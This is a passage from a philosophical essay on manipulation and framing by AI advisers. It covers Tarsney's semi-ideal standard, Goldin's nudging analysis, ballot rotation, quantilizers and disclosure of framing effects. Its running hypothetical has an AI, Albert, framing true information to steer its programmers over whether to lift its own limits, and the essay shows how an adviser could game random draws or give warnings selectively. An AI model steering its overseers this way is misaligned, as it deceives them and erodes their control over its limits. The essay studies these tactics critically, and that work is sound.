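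For beliefs, "further" can be a matter of probability. Suppose a woman thinks a claim is 60% likely and would put it at 70% in semi-ideal conditions. A statement that moves her estimate to 50% or 90% is deceptive, because either change widens the gap from 10 points to 20. A lesson in the history of philosophy is therefore harmless if it brings a student closer to what she would think with more information. For choices, Tarsney compares the option the listener takes with the one she would have taken if the speaker hadn't intervened. The statement is manipulative if it tends to lead her to an option she would consider worse from the semi-ideal position.

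These definitions don't mention the speaker's intentions, and true statements can violate them. A politician who says some people may have to pay higher taxes, knowing that everyone will, leads voters away from what they would believe if they knew the plan.

Tarsney avoids measuring people's beliefs against the truth, or their choices against what is good for them. Such a standard would let an AI hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to lead people to the justified belief that the vaccine is safe. Whoever built the AI would then decide what everyone should think.

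It isn't obvious that Tarsney's own definition avoids this. If people would also judge the vaccine safe in semi-ideal conditions, hiding the side effects moves them towards a belief they would endorse. But it leaves them mistaken about the side effects, so it is deceptive on that question. Similarly, Albert's horror-film version might produce a decision the programmers would endorse, while leaving them with beliefs about exponential growth that they would reject. So an adviser has to meet the standard on every question its words affect, not only on the final decision.

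The definition for choices is also lenient because it compares the listener's choice only with what she would otherwise have done. Suppose the programmers would judge, in semi-ideal conditions, that going to the committee was best, lifting the limits second best and carrying on in ignorance worst. The deadline version then improves on silence, so it isn't manipulative by this definition, even though Albert could have got them to make the best decision. Nor would the definition count it as manipulation if an adviser that earns commission moved someone from a terrible job to a mediocre one when there was a good one on the list. A stricter rule would require the adviser to bring the listener as close as it can to the choice she would endorse. That rule adds a duty to help to the duty not to manipulate, but a decisive adviser is unusually well placed to fulfil it.

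### Why AI systems need a stricter standard

Tarsney doesn't propose this standard for ordinary life. People tolerate a lot of mild deception from each other. A lawyer claims to be confident that the jury will find his client innocent, and a carmaker advertises a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a more credible one. This does limited harm because people expect it and nobody is far better at it than everyone else.

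AI systems weaken both protections. They can write personal messages to millions of people, and future systems may find ways to mislead that break no ordinary rule of honesty. People may also come to rely on AI systems without checking. Tarsney says he trusts navigation apps so blindly that one could easily send him past particular billboards. The usual definition of deception also depends on intent, which is hard to establish for an AI. Tarsney cites Owain Evans and colleagues' argument that strict rules may be more practical for AI systems than for people, because AI systems are easier to monitor and there is less reason to protect a right to lie.

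Semi-ideal conditions are modest enough for researchers to approximate. They could record what people believe before and after talking to an AI, and what they endorse once they have the relevant information and time to think. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model, and developers can easily produce many variants of each one.

He therefore proposes defensive systems, AI systems that add missing context to other AI systems' writing and flag models or organisations that often mislead. Developers could train them by rewarding notes that bring readers to the views other people reached after a long inquiry. Laws or norms could also require AI-generated content to carry a record of the model and version that produced it, the user's prompt, and the full output before anyone edited it. Including the full output would stop a political campaign from quoting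 a trustworthy model selectively.

Tarsney calls this "minimal paternalism". Speakers can still publish misleading content, but they can no longer hide the other side of the story. The approach depends on people responding reasonably once they have seen both sides, and on developers not training the defensive systems to favour a cause.

He also expects defensive systems to have a natural advantage, because it is generally easier to lead people towards what they would believe on reflection than away from it. A misleader usually has to keep some falsehoods consistent and hope that the listener doesn't come across certain facts. Neither difficulty applies to Albert, because both of its versions are true and include the contract and the danger. A record of the prompt would expose a person who had told Albert which decision to aim for, but it would reveal much less if Albert had chosen the aim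 itself. A defensive system could add a note about the contract to the deadline version, but the programmers would still read it after the date.

### Unlimited reflection

Tarsney's definition doesn't specify the order in which the listener receives the information. The order makes no difference on many questions, but it does for someone like the woman with the elderly father, who gives up whichever of her three commitments comes up last. She could read everything ever written about caring for a parent and think for a year, and her conclusion might still depend on what she considered first.

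If a person would endorse the same conclusion after considering everything in any reasonable order, that conclusion is the reference point, r. If her conclusion would vary with the order, there is no single conclusion she "would endorse". Choosing a reference point then raises the same problem as the adviser's choice of presentation, because the order decides the conclusion.

One response is to idealise the listener further. Byrnes considers a standard on which an AI counsels someone if it pushes them towards what an idealised copy of them would conclude with infinite time, and manipulates them if it pushes them away. He thinks the standard deserves consideration, but he isn't sure that such reflection has a definite result. A person might go mad, for example, and many people might never arrive at true beliefs. He also wonders whether an AI that aimed at these conclusions would still accept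 correction from people in the present.

On the first of these doubts, Byrnes cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's criticism of the theory that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealised version of them would value. Carlsmith argues that what someone learns first may affect the values they end up with, even if they eventually learn everything. Early influences often have this effect in ordinary life. In his example, you meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is keen on cryptocurrency, so you move to Delaware with her, read Seneca and start spending time with libertarians. If you had met someone else, you might have come to care about other things. More reflection might correct for such accidents, but nobody has shown that it would.

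It is also unclear what the reflection should include. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it would think it had shown them a better way to live. We can't decide whether the idealised altruist should read the novel by asking which view is right, because on this theory the reflection is supposed to determine what is right for them.

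Letting people choose their own procedure for reflecting may not settle the matter, because they may also be torn about which procedure to use. Asking which one they would choose after ideal reflection is circular, like using the best voting system to find out which voting system is best. Their approval of the procedure afterwards isn't enough either, since effective brainwashing could also produce that approval.

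More knowledge may also make the idealised person a worse guide. Carlsmith pictures a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who warns him not to create a world of happy puppies when he could create something he can't understand. This being may have seen something wonderful or lost touch with everything he cares about. Carlsmith suspects that there is sometimes no fact about which possible selves to trust, and that deciding which to trust is part of deciding who to be.

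That seems right about the woman with the elderly father, but it creates a problem for an adviser told to lead her wherever reflection would. If different ways of reflecting would bring her to different conclusions, an adviser whose wording decides what she concludes can pick the conclusion it prefers and then find a respectable line of reflection that supports it.

### People who choose the same way under every frame

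An adviser might instead look for evidence in what people choose. Goldin (2015), in *Which Way To Nudge?*, separates consistent choosers, who pick the same option however someone frames the choice, from inconsistent choosers, who pick whichever option the frame favours. He assumes that consistent choosers prefer what they pick. But if people lose little time or effort when the frame changes, the change mainly matters to inconsistent choosers, so the frame should suit them. Their choices vary with the frame, so Goldin infers their preferences indirectly.

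In his main example, a sandwich shop gives each customer a free apple or orange. It randomly assigns 1,000 customers to each of three displays:

| Display | Take an orange | Take an apple |
|---|---|---|
| Oranges in front | 825 | 175 |
| Apples in front | 525 | 475 |
| Equally prominent | 600 | 400 |

Goldin assumes that putting a fruit in front never makes anyone less likely to take it. If so, the 175 of every 1,000 customers who take apples when oranges are in front are consistent, and so are the 525 who take oranges when apples are in front. So 700 of every 1,000 customers are consistent, and three-quarters of those prefer oranges.

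If people take the fruit they really prefer when both are equally prominent, 600 in every 1,000 prefer oranges. Of these, 525 are consistent choosers, so only 75 of the 300 inconsistent choosers prefer oranges and the other 225 prefer apples. The shop should therefore put apples in front, because three-quarters of the customers whom the display affects prefer them, even though most of its customers prefer oranges.

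The answer depends heavily on the assumption that the equal display reveals what people want. If 700 of every 1,000 customers really preferred oranges, then 175 of the 300 inconsistent choosers would prefer them, and the shop should put oranges in front.

Goldin's other method, for cases with no such display, is to look at consistent choosers who resemble the inconsistent ones. Suppose 70% of a firm's employees join its pension plan if enrolment is automatic, and 40% do if they have to sign up. In Goldin's invented figures, four-fifths of the employees swayed by the default didn't graduate from college. Among consistent choosers, 62% of graduates want to join, but only 40% of non-graduates do. Weighting those two rates by the inconsistent employees' mix of graduates and non-graduates suggests that about 44% of them would prefer to join, which counts against automatic enrolment. But this works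 only if, within each group, people who follow the default want much the same things as people who don't.

Let β(x) be the share of people who choose y when the frame favours x, and β(y) the share who choose x when it favours y. The share of consistent choosers is β(x) + β(y), and the fraction of them who prefer x is β(y) / (β(x) + β(y)). If an adviser could get everyone to choose whichever option it favoured, both shares would be zero and the fraction would be undefined. Looking at similar people wouldn't help, because none of them would be consistent either.

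A neutral display could still show what people prefer, but an adviser whose every presentation decides what they conclude has no obvious equivalent. Albert could show the programmers a mixture of its two versions, but it has no reason to think any particular mixture would reveal their true preference.

The same thing happens with a single listener. If Albert predicts that a programmer would make the same decision whichever slides it showed him, then under Goldin's approach, this is good evidence of what he wants, but Albert can't influence the decision. If the decision depends on the slides, Albert can influence it but lacks that evidence of what the programmer wants.

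Goldin also assumes that people who choose inconsistently have a preference, so one of their two choices must be a mistake. That is reasonable for someone who grabs the nearest piece of fruit without thinking, but less so for the woman with the elderly father, who may have no hidden preference that either choice could go against. Even if most women in her position gave up work whatever order the questions came in, that would show only what they wanted, and she might be different.

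### Questions with and without a stable answer

A question has a stable reflective answer if a person with enough time would reach the same conclusion after considering the relevant information in any reasonable order. The question of whether the patient's wrist is broken has a stable answer, and the question of whether 98 cases outweigh two probably does too. On such questions, an adviser clearly breaks the non-manipulation norm if it leads someone away from the stable answer, even if everything it says is true.

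On other questions we can still apply a weaker rule, that the adviser may lead the listener only to conclusions she would endorse after at least one reasonable course of reflection. The woman might endorse any of her three arrangements, but she would never endorse leaving her father with no care at all. The programmers might endorse either going to the committee or lifting the limits if Bertram is three months away, but surely not lifting the limits if it is ten years behind. Carlsmith similarly says that idealised selves may disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want to spend their lives eating bricks.

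The weaker rule gives an adviser no way to choose among the conclusions it permits. Counting the paths that lead to each wouldn't settle the woman's case, since the same number lead to every arrangement. Someone also has to decide which courses of reflection are reasonable, and people will disagree about cases like the egoist novel.

But we can sometimes find out whether an answer is stable. Researchers could give similar people the same material in different orders, let them think for several weeks, and see whether their conclusions converge. Asking people whether their views are stable is a poor substitute, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study of philosophers showed. Convergence would also be a matter of degree, since people who disagree after a day might agree after a month.

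Many decisions involve both kinds of question. How fast Bertram is improving and what the contract requires presumably have stable answers, but whether the danger justifies breaking a promise may not have one. Albert can therefore manipulate the programmers about the facts even if reflection wouldn't settle what they should do.

### Agreeing to a method in advance

Even where there is no stable answer, the listener could decide beforehand how she wants the adviser to present things. When the programmers first switched Albert on, they could have told it to always put older facts first, or to always state its own recommendation and argue for it. The order of the slides would then have followed their instructions. Agreement in advance is better evidence than approval afterwards, because the advice can't have produced it. Byrnes likewise says that people should judge an interaction beforehand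 and not in hindsight.

The agreement should be explicit. In a discussion with Seth Herd, Harms imagines wanting on Monday to become someone who feels like exercising by Tuesday, but not trusting an AI to rearrange his brain. An AI that acted on what he wants might change him anyway if it thought his mistrust was unjustified. Harms would rather it followed his instructions and didn't act on the wish. Herd thought the AI should ask Harms when and how he wanted it to influence him.

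Asking is better than guessing, but a decisive adviser can also foresee what answer each way of asking will get. If the programmers would choose "older facts first" after one description of the options and "newest facts first" after another, Albert could steer their decision by steering their choice of method. This is the same problem as choosing a voting system by vote.

However, as with a convention that Albert adopts by itself, this matters less if they settle the method before the case arises. It also helps if someone else draws up the options and the method covers many future questions, so that nobody can choose it to get one particular result. A person may also have a stable view about the method but not about the decision. The woman might be unable to say whether her job matters more than living with her father, but insist, however anyone puts it to her, that the adviser should ask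 what her father wants first.

People can agree to a method without accepting everything that follows from it. The programmers may have expected "older facts first" to apply to routine reports, and may object when it determines how they respond to Bertram. They should be able to change it, but Albert could influence that decision too, for instance by choosing when to remind them of the rule. As a safeguard, changes could apply only to later questions, though this would help little if the present question mattered most.

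The fact that people agreed to a method also shouldn't excuse leading them away from a stable answer, unless they asked for that. A smoker can ask a friend to frighten her into quitting, even by exaggerating. But programmers who have only chosen an order for their slides haven't agreed to let Albert mislead them about exponential growth.

Before they knew about Bertram, the programmers agreed to let the oversight committee decide whether to speed Albert up. That doesn't give Albert a reason to show them the committee version, because they didn't agree on how Albert should describe the situation to them, and they now have to decide whether to keep the agreement at all.

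## Randomizing the presentation or giving several

If the programmers never agreed on how Albert should present things, Albert could toss a coin to choose between the committee version and the deadline version. It could also show them both versions, or tell them that their decision depends on which one they see.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Martin Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland, holds that manipulation requires someone who wants to control another person's beliefs or actions in an underhand way. On this view, a government that gives people time to cancel a purchase isn't manipulating them if it doesn't mind whether they cancel. A coin used to choose a layout can't manipulate anyone either, because it doesn't want anything. Ivanković and Moles quote a 2013 paper in which Wilkinson defends random layouts because they leave no person "under anyone else's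 control".

Albert could use this defence only if it couldn't predict or repeat the toss. Computers usually calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value, so Albert could try different starting values until it got the version it preferred. The programmers would have to toss the coin themselves, and Albert would have to accept the result.

Some critics think randomising is often impractical. Ivanković and Moles find it hard to say what randomising the layout of a park would mean. Thaler and Sunstein (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, point out that arranging a cafeteria at random would scatter the salad ingredients along the counter and separate the hamburgers from the buns. Shlomo Cohen (2013) raised a similar doubt about a doctor whose patient has come for help. However, a doctor could easily toss a coin to decide whether to give the survival rate or the death rate, and an AI system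 could do the same in every conversation, but patients would probably not be glad to learn of it afterwards.

Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, accepts that randomising avoids deliberate nudging, "though this seems silly". A designer could also avoid it by choosing whatever is cheapest or most beautiful. But Grill sees nothing wrong with intending to influence people. For example, nobody has a complaint if someone picks one of two warning signs for a power station because it will make people more careful. Grill concludes, much as Ivanković and Moles do, that leaving a setting as it is needs as much justification as changing it.

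That seems right about the sign, since hardly anyone wants an electric shock. But Grill also says influence can be wrong when its aim isn't a legitimate concern of the influencer. Whoever runs a power station is entitled to keep people away from it, but it isn't obvious that Albert is entitled to decide whether Albert's programmers keep a promise. Choosing the presentation by coin flip makes more sense when the adviser isn't entitled to decide the matter.

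Ivanković and Moles have a stronger objection. A random draw might pick a harmful layout, such as the one that promotes iron-enriched food. People may get hurt if the manager can't veto it, but if she can, she is shaping their choices again. Once she has ruled out the harmful layouts, she might as well rule out the useless ones too. Albert would face the same pressure, because it would have to keep the horror-film version out of the draw.

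However, a veto doesn't give the manager back all her control. If she rejects two layouts out of ten to make sure nobody is poisoned, chance still decides whether her customers see the pasta or the salad first. She can reject every layout she has good reason to reject, and leave the choice among the rest to chance. For Albert, that would mean rejecting every version that explains the situation badly, and tossing the coin between the two that explain it equally well.

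### Whoever makes the list sets the odds

Suppose four framings survive the vetoes, and three of them lead the listener to conclusion A and one to conclusion B. The adviser could draw fairly in several ways:

| How the adviser draws | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly among the four framings | 75% | 25% |
| Evenly among five, after splitting B's framing into two wordings | 60% | 40% |
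| Evenly between the two conclusions, then among the framings that lead to the one drawn | 50% | 50% |

More generally, if *a* wordings lead the listener to A and *b* lead to B, choosing one at random with equal chances gives A a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*). An adviser that can write as many wordings as it likes can therefore set almost any odds. If it writes 97 slightly different wordings for B and keeps the original three for A, the listener reaches B 97% of the time, even though every wording is true and the draw is fair.

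Drawing at random between conclusions prevents this, but the adviser can also split a conclusion. If "lift the limits" becomes "lift them for a week" and "lift them for good", the chance of drawing the committee's conclusion falls from a half to a third. An even draw also gives a weak conclusion the same chance as a strong one, as long as some framing leads to it.

Random ordering has the same weakness. The woman with the elderly father gives up whichever of her three commitments comes up last, so if the adviser shuffles them, she leaves him alone during the day one time in three. If the adviser instead treats company in the morning and company in the afternoon as separate questions, she gives up company for him only when her job and his living with her both come up before either of those questions, which happens in four of the 24 possible orders. Dividing the subject this way lowers her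 father's chance of spending the day alone to one in six.

Choosing examples at random works better than choosing a wording at random, as long as someone other than the adviser has decided what counts as one case. If 98 cases support A and two support B, and the listener sees three drawn at random, she will see a majority for B on average once in 1,650 draws. Those odds depend on the evidence, while the odds in a random choice of wording depend on how many wordings someone wrote.

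### Rotating the names on a ballot

Election officials have used a version of this remedy for decades, because candidates can gain votes just by coming first on the ballot. California draws the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of names. For statewide offices, it then rotates the names from one assembly district to the next, so each candidate comes first in a similar number of districts.

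Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai used this lottery to measure the effect of ballot order in elections from 1978 to 2002. Being listed first generally raised a major-party candidate's vote share by one to three percentage points in primaries, and a candidate's share in nonpartisan races by about three points. In general elections, they found a significant effect only for minor parties and nonpartisan offices. Order seems to have mattered most when voters couldn't rely on a major party's label.

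Suppose a candidate in a two-person race would get 50.5% of the vote if she were listed first on every ballot and 47.5% if she were listed second. Whoever chose a single order for all the ballots would decide the winner. If the order is rotated so that each candidate is listed first on half the ballots, she gets about 49% and loses, whichever candidate the printer prefers.

Rotating the names on a ballot works because the list of candidates is short and someone else settles it before the ballot is designed. Each candidate is listed only once, however the name could be written, so there is no dispute about how to weight them. A party could still try to gain extra places by entering several similar candidates, so the method depends on the nomination rules.

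An AI developer could copy part of this by requiring every answer to a question like Albert's to present the case for waiting and the case for acting in separate sections, in random order. The adviser would still choose the wording of both sections, and the possible wordings don't form a short, fixed list.

### Taking the weights from ordinary advice

A proposal from AI safety research offers another way to set the odds. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor described an AI system that picks at random from the better actions in some ordinary range instead of looking for the best possible action. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 survey of problems with building AI agents, explains the appeal with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe, while a picker who searches hard for the most extreme apple may end up choosing only among bad ones. The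 survey adds that this works without anyone having to trust a particular apple.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition. The designer supplies a base distribution P, which is the ordinary probability of each action, along with a measure of how good each action is and a fraction q. The system ranks the actions from best to worst and draws from the top q of P, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 10%, it discards the worst 90% of ordinary behaviour and makes the rest up to ten times as likely.

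For advice, P could be the range of explanations that competent engineers would ordinarily write for colleagues, ranked by how well readers would understand them. If 70% of the best tenth would lead the programmers to the committee, Albert's draw would have a 70% chance of doing the same. Splitting the deadline framing into two wordings wouldn't change this, because the two would share the probability engineers gave the original. Under the 2022 definition, when several actions tie at the cut-off, the system divides the remaining probability between them in proportion to P, so ordinary practice would also set the odds between Albert's two equally clear versions.

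Quantilizing makes extreme presentations rare. If one ordinary explanation in 10,000 resembles the horror-film version, at most one in 1,000 of Albert's would. But it does little to prevent ordinary steering. Suppose Albert ranked explanations by whether they got the limits lifted, and 30% of ordinary ones did. Albert picks from the top tenth, so its explanation would always get them lifted. The method protects the programmers only if it ranks explanations by something other than the conclusion they lead to.

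Randomizing also makes the advice worse. If the clarity of ordinary explanations follows a bell curve, the top tenth is on average about 1.75 standard deviations clearer than the mean, while the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 clearer. Drawing from the top hundredth raises the average to 2.7, but it can make a rare and dangerous explanation a hundred times as likely as it ordinarily is. Somebody has to choose the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents that randomize in this way, takes the threshold as given and lists as an open problem how an agent could set it for itself.

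The base distribution is harder still, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted one would come from. On unfamiliar subjects, there is little human advice to copy. Hardly any engineer, for example, has had to explain to colleagues that a rival AI is about to overtake theirs. On familiar subjects, the existing advice may be biased. If doctors usually describe an operation by its survival rate, an adviser that copies them will nudge patients towards surgery. That bias would predate the adviser and play no part in its plans, so copying it is compatible with neutrality of aim, though it may still be a bad bias to have.

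### Whose conclusion it is

Blumenthal-Barby (2013), in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, holds that a preference isn't really a patient's own if someone else produced it by exploiting flaws in her thinking. One of the paper's comparisons, from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, is to a demon playing a piano whose keys are wired to a person's brain cells, so that each chord makes her decide something.

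Now suppose the demon leaves and a cat walks over the keys. Nobody controls the person any more, but her decisions are no more her own than before. Tossing a coin to choose between two framings is much milder, since the listener still weighs real reasons, but it likewise takes control away from the adviser without giving any to the listener. Harry Frankfurt would allow that a preference someone else planted can become the listener's own if she identifies with it, but that could happen whether an adviser or a coin chose the framing.

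Choosing the order by coin toss is therefore a remedy for domination, even though the woman's decision still depends on the order of some questions. The remedy is more useful when an adviser talks to many people. Suppose 1,000 people ask Claude about a new job, and 200 of them will choose whichever job it describes first. If Claude tosses a coin each time, about 100 of the 200 will stay and 100 will leave, so a widely used system no longer pushes them all in the same direction. Its developer can also compare the choices people make under each order to find out how many the order sways.

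Each of the 200 still has a job that depended on a coin flip, and what is fair across a population may not satisfy any particular person in it. Thaler and Sunstein object that if a city randomised the layout of its school cafeterias, children at some schools would eat worse than children at others. When two patients need the same kidney, a lottery can be justified to the loser because only one of them could have it. But every school could have put the fruit at eye level, so telling a child that her school had an equal chance doesn't answer her complaint.

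Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, argues that a nudge undermines a patient's consent exactly when it can't be justified to that patient. A doctor could justify to her choosing between two wordings by coin toss if neither would have served her better. But if one of them would have helped her understand the operation, treating all patients the same way is a poor justification for the toss.

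### Giving both framings

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp suggested that doctors give patients all the relevant framings, such as the survival rate and the death rate. Chwang (2015) rejects this in *Consent's Been Framed*. A cautious patient may become more hopeful than she'd like whenever she hears the word "survival", even if the doctor also mentions death. Patients may also give more weight to whichever figure they hear first, in which case "90% survive and 10% die" and "10% die and 90% survive" would just be two longer framings. Director makes the same point about order in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*.

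A picture doesn't solve the problem either. Chwang cites evidence that pie charts can remove the usual framing effect, but someone still has to choose the colours. If a patient pays more attention to red, she may refuse the operation when the deaths are red and agree to it when the survivors are red.

This shows that giving both framings doesn't fully solve the problem, but it may still help, since several experiments found that people who saw both wordings were harder to sway. For a patient whose answer depends on which figure comes first, Chwang instead wants to make her decision the same under every wording. He requires that she actually agree, and that she would have agreed however the doctor had put it. It isn't enough that she would have agreed if she had been immune to framing, because nobody can check that and it isn't her actual consent.

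A human doctor can only guess whether that is true. Albert would know, because it can predict what each programmer would decide after every presentation. It could use this ability, which also lets it steer people, to look for an explanation after which reordering the slides would no longer change anyone's mind. But for someone whose values are unsettled, there may be no such explanation, or there may be several that leave her firmly attached to different conclusions.

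### Advisers with opposed briefs

Another way to give both sides is to have a different adviser argue for each, as courts do. Suppose each adviser may show the listener up to three cases, and she sides with the majority of the cases she sees. If 98 cases support A and two support B, the adviser for A shows three and the adviser for B can find only two, so she concludes A. A single adviser could have led her to B. Opposed advisers therefore protect well against steering when the evidence is lopsided.

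Opposing advisers help less on close questions. When six cases support A and four support B, each adviser shows three, and the listener sees a tie. Even when 98 cases support one side and two support the other, she sees three against two, which looks close. She would learn far more by asking each adviser how many cases it had left, since one would have to say 95 and the other none.

Both advisers must also be able to answer each other, and one of them has to speak last. If the programmers would follow whichever adviser they heard last, a coin flip could decide the order, and with only two possible orders it would be easy to choose the probability of each. But the programmers' decision would still depend on the coin flip. And if the same company trained both advisers, it might have left the same arguments out of each.

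### Asking questions

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, wants AI systems to behave more like a good philosophy tutor, who asks questions and doesn't try to win the student over. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks about a man who looks at his watch at noon, not realising that it stopped at twelve. His belief that it is noon is true and he has a good reason for it, but most people say that he doesn't know the time, and many then give up the definition. Koralus thinks the new view is the student's own, even though the tutor asked the question.

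Koralus thinks the student's conclusion is his own because the question helps him towards a view that would survive the other relevant questions he might consider. Putting something as a question doesn't guarantee this. A hungry man in a hurry is about to order fish and vegetables when the delivery app asks whether he has seen what's most popular today. He worries that he is missing out and orders the popular dish, though he would have kept to the fish if he'd thought about it.

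Koralus admits that a tutor's opinion guides which questions come up. The student can still answer them differently, and often can't tell what the tutor thinks. This protects students from human tutors, who can't be sure what a student will say, but much less from Albert, which can predict every answer. The adviser that settled where the elderly father would live only asked honest questions.

The better protection is that the adviser needn't choose the questions. Koralus observes that philosophers who disagree about the answers often agree about which questions a decent piece of work must address, and he wants AI systems to draw on lists of such questions from many communities of inquirers. As with the ballot, others would decide what goes on the list, though these lists would be longer and vaguer. The adviser should have to cover all the important questions before it stops, because otherwise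 it could end the conversation as soon as the listener reached the conclusion the adviser preferred.

### Telling listeners that the framing matters

Chwang's own remedy is to tell patients about framing effects, at length if necessary. He cites one study in which the effect was smaller after people were briefly told to think like a scientist, and another in which it disappeared when people filled in a questionnaire about each treatment's advantages and disadvantages and the information that had mattered most to them. Director is extremely doubtful that such methods work, and the philosophers who were swayed by framing effects they already knew about are evidence for that doubt. Koralus thinks a general notice that an AI may contain nudges would be as pointless as the cookie banners on European websites.

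Such a notice would also often be wrong. Koralus points out that people make many choices much the same way however the options are worded, and that reliable framing effects are hard to find. An adviser that attached the notice to the scan of a broken wrist would only teach people to ignore its notices.

Albert can tell the programmers that they themselves will go to the committee if they see the contract first, and will lift the limits if they see the date first. This is much more specific than what the philosophers knew, which was that framing can affect people in general. Nobody had told them that their own answer would have been different under the other wording.

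Director asks in a footnote whether disclosing an order effect might bring the problem back at another level. It might for Albert, since a warning also has to be worded. Chwang considers a similar worry, that however the doctor describes an operation, a patient might agree to it if told to think like a scientist and refuse it if told to think like an insurance agent. He replies that there is no evidence that this happens, and that a doctor could warn her about it if it did. Doctors don't have to teach patients chemistry before operating, and they don't have to remove every bias either, only the most important ones they can reasonably be expected to know about.

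This is a sensible standard for doctors, but Albert knows about all of its effects on the programmers, so its only excuse is their limited time and patience. Whether that excuse is good enough depends on how quickly the effects shrink as Albert adds warnings. If each warning halved the number of people the presentation could sway, 200 in 1,000 would fall to 25 after three warnings, and hardly anyone would worry about those. If the number stayed at 200, the warnings would be useless. We can't tell by logic alone which will happen.

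Another reason to doubt that the regress goes on for ever is that, however Albert words its warning, the programmers learn the same fact, that different slides would have changed their decision. A sensible person stops trusting a thermometer if its reading depends on which hand holds it, whichever reading she saw. The programmers have a similar reason to stop trusting their verdict, and a warning about the first warning would strengthen it. So the warnings all favour suspending judgement, and someone who does so is responding to evidence about her own thinking.

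Suspending judgement is easier for a belief than for a decision, because Bertram will overtake Albert in three months whether or not the programmers have made up their minds. People who have just learned not to trust their own verdict will probably want somebody else's, and the obvious source is the oversight committee. The warning is therefore not neutral, but it still seems fair because it gives them a real reason to want a second opinion.

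Albert could abuse such warnings by giving them only when the programmers were about to lift the limits. Suppose presentation can sway 200 people, 100 leaning towards A and 100 towards B, and half of those who hear a warning change their minds. If the adviser warns everyone, the split stays at 100 to 100. If it warns only those leaning towards B, 150 end up choosing A. An adviser that gives warnings should give them whenever the verdict depends on the presentation, whichever way the listener is leaning.

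There may be no right answer for the woman with the elderly father to misread, so the thermometer is a poor comparison for her. But once the adviser has told her that a different order of questions would have changed her choice, she could wait a week, talk to her father, or go through the three arrangements side by side. She might still choose the same arrangement, but she would have considered the other two and rejected them.
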